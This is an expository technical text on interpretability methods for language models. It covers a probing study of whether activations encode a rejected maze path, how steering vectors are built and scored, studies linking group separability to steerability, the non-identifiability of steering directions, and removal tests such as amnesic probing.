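In *Before the Choice*, a preprint from November 2026, Sion Israel Sion tested whether a model's activations just before it chooses between two paths contain information about the path it will reject. The experiment did not concern a trait, but Sion had to revise the interpretation of a null result several times as controls exposed problems.

Each model read descriptions of small mazes and answered with one letter. In each maze, actions A and B led along separate branches to different rewards. Sion first checked whether each model could do the task, because a null result from a model that guesses would be hard to interpret. Three models failed this check. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B-it, chose correctly in all 60 two-step mazes and in 48 of 60 four-step ones.

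The probe read the last token before the answer and had to pick the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. The two mazes in each pair had the same best action but different rejected branches, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. Random guessing would succeed on 1 in 36 pairs, or about 0.028. Sion had discarded an earlier target because it always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path.

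Sion chose the probe on development data, fixed the criteria in advance and used a sealed test set only once. On 293 pairs, the probe's accuracy was 0.020, while a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's answer reached 0.195. The hypothesis failed the test, and the activations appeared to contain less information about the rejected path than the text did.

In the development data, the probe could not reliably identify even labels that were printed in the prompt and belonged to the chosen path. The activations were usable, since simple linear probes on them could predict which action the model would choose with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00. The original probe failed because it represented each candidate label as a fixed vector, computed outside the context of the maze, and compared the activation with that vector.

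Sion replaced these with contextual vectors, the model's own activations where the labels appeared in the prompt. Paired accuracy for the rejected path rose to about 0.69. But each maze had only two states at that depth, one on each branch, and a control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one reached 0.818. The new probe could therefore have succeeded without reading anything about the rejected path.

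To block this shortcut, Sion redesigned the mazes so that the rejected branch split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two mazes in a pair differed in which continuation led to the reward. In the main condition, the labels appeared before the lines that differed, so the labels' contextual vectors were identical in both mazes. A probe that used only these vectors and the model's choice would give the same answer for both mazes, so it could be right at most half the time.

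Sion also had to correct the definition of chance. The original plan was to count the pairs in which both answers were right and compare that proportion with 0.25. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two mazes gets both right in half the pairs, even with no information about the correct answer. In simulations, this strategy produced a false positive every time. Sion switched to scoring each maze separately against 0.5 and used a randomisation test that kept related mazes together.

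This time the probe also had to pass a positive control, which was to identify the first state on the chosen path among 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. Its accuracy was only 0.399. Accuracy for the rejected continuation was 0.479, but Sion classified that result as inconclusive because the probe had failed the much simpler control task.

Part of the problem was the layer. Sion had selected layer 56 using scores on the main question, which were all close to chance, so the choice was nearly random. At layer 40, the control reached 0.752 and was still improving with more training mazes. Sion therefore added 3,000 mazes and chose the layer using only the positive control, on mazes set aside for that purpose. Because this choice did not depend on the main question, it could not inflate the main result.

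On new mazes, the control now reached 0.886. A second control, predicting how the chosen path continued, reached 0.756. For the rejected path, accuracy was 0.521 (95 per cent interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18).

Sion does not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the rejected path. The final result was exploratory and came from one model, one kind of probe and one layer. When the differing lines came before the labels, accuracy was 0.703, so the result depended on the order of the text. Sion considered a new sealed test with about 600 groups of related mazes but did not run it, because it would have detected a true advantage of 0.02 over chance only about 35 per cent of the time.

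Sion also rejects the opposite error of explaining away every failure. When a null observation is sensitive and powerful enough, it "must be allowed to constrain a specific hypothesis". By that standard, the last result counts against the hypothesis that the rejected continuation was as readable as the chosen one. If it had been, accuracy should have been near 0.756, far above the interval's upper end of 0.557. The comparison is rough, because the second control included mazes in which the label vectors could differ. But it is reasonable evidence that much less could be decoded with this probe, at this layer, about the rejected path than about the chosen one.

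## Steering as a second test of whether the trait is represented

A probe only reads activations, whereas steering changes them. If adding a direction makes the model more sycophantic, then activations along that direction can affect its answers, which a probe alone cannot show. Steering is also useful after a probe gives a null result, because adding a direction can still change the model's behavior.

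### How steering works and how researchers score it

The usual steering vector is $\mu$, the difference between the group means at one layer. The researcher gives the model a new prompt and lets it run up to that layer. She then adds a multiple of the vector to the activation,

$$h \;\to\; h + \lambda\mu$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the steering strength. At $\lambda = 1$, the shift takes the average text without the trait to the average text with it, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the other way. If the model writes a longer answer, she repeats the addition at every new token.

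Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a common score for multiple-choice questions. In one of their datasets, which tests for short-sightedness, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and the letter next to the 10 dollars is the answer that shows the trait. They measure the model's preference for that letter by the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

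$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

They average $m$ over the test prompts at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of this line is the steerability. Since the strengths are symmetric around zero, it is

$$s = \frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\,\bar m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\lambda \lambda\,\bar m(\lambda)$$

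With a slope of 1, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the trait's answer by about 2.7 on a typical prompt. A slope near zero means steering has no consistent effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect. The slope doesn't depend on how often the model chose that answer before steering.

For small shifts, the later layers respond roughly linearly. If $\bar g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation, averaged over the test prompts, then

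$$s \approx \bar g \cdot \mu$$

Steerability therefore depends on how far apart the group means are in the directions that affect the answer. This formula does not include the noise within the groups, whereas d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio both divide by that noise, so the two tests can disagree.

### Four combinations of results

| | Steering changes the behaviour | Steering does not change the behaviour |
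|---|---|---|
| **The groups separate** | The activations contain information about the trait, and shifting them along this direction affects the answer | The model may not use the information at this point, or the probe may be reading something else, such as wording |
| **The groups do not separate** | The probe may have missed a real difference, or steering may produce the behaviour in an unusual way | The model may lack a usable direction for the trait, or both tests may share a mistake in the texts, labels or tokens |

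After a null result, steering is most informative if it works. In the earlier example with equal noise in 4,096 dimensions and group means 2 apart, a direction estimated from 100 texts per group had an AUROC of only 0.62 on new texts. But the estimate $\hat\mu = \mu + \varepsilon$ still contains the whole of $\mu$, and steering with it has an effect of about

$$\bar g \cdot \hat\mu = \bar g \cdot \mu + \bar g \cdot \varepsilon$$

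If $\bar g$ points along $\mu$, the first term is $2\lVert\bar g\rVert$, while the second has a standard deviation of $0.14\lVert\bar g\rVert$. The sampling error is much longer than $\mu$ (a length of about 9, compared with 2), but it hardly affects the answer because it points in a random direction. It is also small compared with the noise in a single activation, which has a length of about 64. The same 200 texts can therefore give a good steering vector and a poor probe.

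This advantage shrinks if the answer depends mostly on things other than the trait. For example, if the cosine between $\bar g$ and $\mu$ is 0.1, the trait contributes $0.2\lVert\bar g\rVert$ to the slope, not much more than the sampling error. To see how large a slope can arise by chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels within pairs, compute new vectors and steer with those.

Cases where the groups separate but steering has no effect are easier to explain. Information can remain in the residual stream after the model stops using it, as in the image models whose final layer still contained the count of objects but no longer affected the answer. The researcher may also have steered at the wrong token. In the multiple-choice experiments, she steers at the token before the answer letter, where the model is choosing the letter, but she reads the activation at the letter itself, where the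 model is about to predict a closing bracket. The direction she finds there may describe the choice the model has already made without influencing it.

If both tests fail, the second failure adds less evidence than it seems to. Both tests depend on the same contrast set and usually on the same $\mu$, so poor labels can make both fail even if the model represents the trait.

### Behaviours that resist steering

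Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors for 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Many behaviours were unsteerable, judging by the median effect over individual prompts. Datasets that steered well in one model tended to do so in the other. Tan and colleagues suggest that the unsteerable datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the models may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that each label may combine several behaviours that the model treats separately.

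Bas and Novak (2025) describe this result too strongly in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, where they write that many behaviours remained unsteerable across all layers and strengths. Tan and colleagues swept all layers on validation data to choose one for the main experiments. The best layer was similar for many datasets, so they used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. A behaviour that responds best at an unusual layer could look unsteerable in those experiments.

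The average slope can also be near zero when steering has large effects on individual prompts. In some datasets, including the one about short-sightedness, the prompts formed two clusters, and steering sometimes moved one cluster towards the trait and the other away from it. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. Part of the variation came from the answer format. One dataset was easier to steer when the trait's answer was B and another when it was A, although the researchers had balanced the letters. A researcher who finds a slope near zero should therefore check the effects on individual prompts before concluding that steering did nothing.

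### Evidence that separability predicts steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked why some of these datasets are easier to steer than others. For each of 36 datasets, they computed a steering vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 prompts and tested it on 500 others. They also projected the activations onto the line through the two group means and calculated d′. The groups separated clearly along this line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones. Datasets with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Such prompts made up about a third of the total, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

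Braun's thesis, an extended version of the study, gives a geometric reason. A typical difference between paired activations was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. In the least steerable datasets, the differences point in such varied directions that they largely cancel when averaged into the steering vector.

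Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture the behaviours that steer poorly. Cancellation fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the texts in a dataset did not consistently show one behaviour. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, and they gave similar results on the same dataset. The prompt format is therefore an unlikely cause, but poor questions or labels, which all seven shared, are still possible causes.

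The thesis also reports that linear discriminant analysis completely separated the groups in a weakly steerable dataset, although they overlapped along the difference of means. Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the discriminant, where Cover's count predicts a clean split for almost any labels. The separation therefore does not establish that the trait was readable or that steering had used the wrong direction.

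Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the relationship more widely, in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Of their 38 datasets, 26 covered personas, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. They compared the signal-to-noise ratio with steerability for every combination of dataset and layer, and found a correlation of $r = 0.76$ (0.69 to 0.82 across models), which means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 58 per cent of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer, so the ratio also helps predict which layer will respond best to steering for a given dataset.

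The signal-to-noise ratio would correlate somewhat with steerability even if the noise within groups were irrelevant, because a longer $\mu$ tends to raise both the ratio and the slope $\bar g \cdot \mu$. But on the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length of $\mu$ alone in five of the six models, so the noise within groups appears to matter as well.

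To explain the relationship, they generated artificial activations from a known feature direction and many irrelevant ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one, and a much weaker correlation of −0.33 with the number of irrelevant features active at a time. They infer that the ratio predicts steering because it reflects whether the estimated direction is correct.

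This explanation is plausible, but the artificial test could hardly have come out differently. The two groups differed systematically only along the true feature, so only sampling error could move the estimated direction away from it. Every run also used 400 pairs, and when the number of pairs is fixed, the expected cosine depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio. In a real contrast set, if every sycophantic answer is also longer and warmer, these differences can raise the ratio while turning $\mu$ away from sycophancy.

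### A study that found no correlation

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship between separation and steering. The behaviours ranged from double spacing and talking like a pirate to sycophancy and impersonating Marie Curie. They extracted a vector for each behaviour at layer 15 with a version of the persona vectors pipeline, and GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100. The correlation was −0.045, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone cannot explain the gap between this result and 0.76.

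The most likely explanation is that Bas and Novak did not measure separability. In one passage, they describe the predictor as the average activation difference between positive and negative examples. But in their list of the statistics used in the analysis, they describe it as the difference in trait expression, as scored by the judge, between the texts used to build the vector. The regression supports the second description. A slope of −0.055 and a correlation of −0.045 imply that the predictor's standard deviation was about 0.8 times that of the steering scores. Such similar spreads are easy to explain if both quantities were on the judge's 0 to 100 scale, but would be a coincidence if the predictor were a distance between activations.

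If the predictor was an activation difference, it was not divided by the spread within the groups. Its length also depends on the sample size, because sampling error makes $\hat\mu$ longer when there are fewer texts. Bas and Novak saw the raw difference shrink as they added examples, while steering improved. This shows only that the raw length is a poor measure of separation, but they take it as further evidence that separation is a poor predictor.

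Their measure of success also differs from steerability. They used the average trait score of the steered answers without subtracting the unsteered model's score, so a model that is already agreeable will get a high score even if the vector does nothing. They also used strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell as the answers became incoherent, so for most behaviours a line fitted over the whole range would slope downwards. In the multiple-choice experiments with reported strengths, the slopes come from strengths of 1.5 or less, where incoherent answers are less likely.

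Finally, the behaviours may need more than a shift along one direction. Steered impersonations of public figures scored 51.4 on average, compared with 89.1 for prompting the same model. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Differences between categories could hide a correlation within each one. Testing only layer 15 may have obscured it further if formatting and personality respond best to steering at different layers.

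The positive studies are therefore better evidence about separability, but only for multiple-choice questions. To test whether the relationship holds for written answers, researchers would need to measure d′ on held-out texts for a set such as these 50 behaviours and compare it with the gain over the unsteered model.

### Different directions with the same effect

Even a successful steering experiment does not identify the direction the model uses for the trait. To first order, the effect on the answer depends only on the single number $\bar g \cdot v$. Adding any vector perpendicular to $\bar g$ to $v$ leaves the slope unchanged, and in 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent vectors of this kind.

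Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, which covers the model's whole output. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the output logits with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors have the same effect on every logit, as far as the linear approximation holds. They conclude that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. However, an exact equivalent must satisfy this condition for every prompt, and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. A model also usually has many more possible tokens than dimensions, so there may be no nonzero $v_0$ at all. The argument is more convincing as a claim about approximate equivalence, since many directions probably have little effect on the output.

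One test of the claim used vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a random perpendicular component to the vector changed the style scores of the steered texts by only 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations on average. But steering with the random component alone gave 96 to 101 per cent of the original vector's score. The tables give no scores for unsteered text, so perhaps none of the vectors changed the style much.

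In a second experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the logits directly. They divided the change caused by adding a perpendicular vector to the original vector $v$ by the change caused by replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was below 1 in all six cases, which they interpret as evidence of equivalence. But it would be below 1 even if every direction affected the logits equally, because adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moves the activation by $\lVert v \rVert$, while replacing $v$ with a random one moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v \rVert$. The expected ratio is therefore $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and the six reported ratios average 0.70.

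Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that different directions can steer equally well. Their seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but on average the vectors had similar effects, and each shifted the answers towards the trait. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are almost perpendicular, but they can still have the same effect if each has about a quarter of its length along $\bar g$ and the rest points in unrelated directions. The effects were less alike on individual prompts, where some kinds of prompt gave negatively correlated results.

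For a researcher with a null result, steering can therefore show that a direction influences the behaviour, but not that the trait normally varies along it. The steering direction and the one along which the trait normally varies may not separate the groups equally well. Adding to the steering direction a long perpendicular component along which ordinary activations are very noisy would barely change the steering effect but could reduce d′ to nearly zero.

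### Behaviour that steering creates

Steering can also produce the behaviour through a process the model does not normally use. At a strength of 20, the researcher shifts each activation by 20 times the distance between the group means, far beyond anything in the contrast set. The later layers then process activations unlike those they received in training, so the resulting answer may be weak evidence of how the model ordinarily comes to flatter a user.

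A steering vector could raise a model's hallucination score simply by disrupting the model, because a model that is no longer responding to the question will often make things up. This may have happened in Bas and Novak's experiments, where steering raised the score by more than 60 points compared with prompting. They conclude that the model has a distinct representation of hallucination, but across all behaviours, steering also reduced the average coherence score from about 88 to 49.3 and relevance from about 80 to 44.0. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the increase is due to disruption.

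Steering near the end of the model may affect words more than traits. Adding the right vector after the last layer directly raises the logits of chosen tokens, such as "absolutely" and "brilliant", so the answers will sound more flattering even if the model has no representation of sycophancy. Small strengths and middle layers make this problem less likely, but they don't rule it out.

### Removing a direction to see whether the model uses it

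A removal test checks whether the model depends on information already in its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. In one experiment, the researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT's activations before the layer that predicts words.

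To remove the property, they train a linear probe and project the activations so that nothing remains along its direction. They train a new probe on the result, remove its direction too, and continue until linear probes can no longer predict the property. If the removed directions $w_1, \dots, w_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, each activation becomes

$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (w_j \cdot h)\, w_j$$

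The rest of the model then runs on $h'$. Removing any $k$ directions may do some damage, so the researchers also remove $k$ random ones for comparison. If removing the property changes the predictions much more than removing random directions does, the model was probably using the property or something closely related to it. If the change is no larger, the property was readable from the activations, but the model did not need it at that point.

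Elazar and colleagues concluded that probing performance is not correlated with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026).

Removal partly answers the objection that steering creates behaviour. For a direction $w$ of length 1, steering by an amount $\lambda$ changes the answer by about $\lambda\,(g \cdot w)$, where $g$ is the gradient for that prompt, and the researcher can make $\lambda$ as large as she likes. Removal sets the component of the activation $h$ along $w$ to zero, which changes the answer by about $-(w \cdot h)(g \cdot w)$, so its effect depends on how large that component already was. If the answer is very sensitive to $w$ but ordinary activations lie close to zero along it, steering will have a large effect and removal almost none. If ordinary activations all lie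 near some other value along $w$, the researcher should set the component to its average instead, because zero would itself be unusual.

Both positive and negative results can mislead. If sycophancy and politeness share a direction, removing it affects both, and a comparison with random directions doesn't show which one mattered. Truong cites a further requirement from Ravfogel and colleagues, that an intervention should change one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and have an effect that the researchers predicted. Removal may also have no effect because later layers recover the trait from another token or from a nonlinear pattern that the projection left in place.

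Amnesic probing has nothing to remove after a null result, because the first probe fails on held-out texts. But if the researcher still has a vector that steers the model, she can remove that direction at every token and count how often the model flatters users on ordinary prompts. If flattery drops much more than it does when she removes random directions, and her other measures of the model's answers stay the same, the model was probably using information along that direction, even though her probe could not separate the groups.
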